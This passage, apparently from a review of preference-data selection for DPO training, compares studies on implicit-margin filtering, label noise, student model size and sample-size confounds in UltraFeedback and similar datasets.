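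The results conflict most on UltraFeedback pairs with negative implicit margins. In *Less is More*, training on the most negative pairs gave a win rate of 37%, against 83% for random pairs. In the other study, a rule that selects the lowest margins first did slightly better than random selection. A likely reason is that the studies computed margins with different models. A model trained on part of a dataset learns the usual pattern of its labels, so a strongly negative margin indicates a label that breaks the pattern. A model with a different training history may give a negative margin because the chosen response differs from its own usual outputs. The studies also used different student models and benchmarks, so this explanation needs to be tested by swapping the selecting models between the two setups.

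The same distinction matters for pairs that a script has labelled by model size. If a model trained on such pairs has learned the larger model's style, its implicit margins will be largest where that style is most obvious, and a rule that keeps large margins will strengthen the model's reliance on style. Selective DPO has the same weakness, because both halves of the dataset contain the same stylistic clue. An external judge is less likely to share this bias, though it may have others. All six papers test their rules on pairs that people or models have judged, so these predictions about size-labelled pairs are inferences.

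Label noise explains another part of the disagreement. If close pairs are often mislabelled, removing them raises the ordering accuracy. This is why filtering by the true gap helped in some of Gao, Alon and Metzler's noise experiments but not when labels were flipped at random. Gao and colleagues found that hard pairs caused a larger drop on UltraFeedback, which contains known labelling errors, than on a smaller dataset with a reputation for quality. When the labels are reliable, a small margin is a weaker reason to discard a pair.

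Even a correctly labelled pair helps only if the student can learn from it. In Cai and colleagues' coding experiments, where every label was verified, only the largest student improved from DPO with its own failures as the rejected responses. This fits the Qwen results, in which the larger model could use more of the hard data. The training method may matter too, as *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* argues. A rule that discards pairs too hard for a small model could remove data that would help a larger one.

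Results can also appear to disagree only because they come from different amounts of data. Raising a margin threshold always removes pairs, so a worse result may come from having too few pairs rather than from their wide gaps. He and colleagues avoided this by giving each range of gaps the same number of pairs. To test a single rule, its selection can be compared with a random subset of the same size, but one subset may be unusually good or bad by chance. Where a rule leads by only a point, as the low-margin rule does, a developer would need several random subsets and several training runs to know whether the choice of pairs made the difference.
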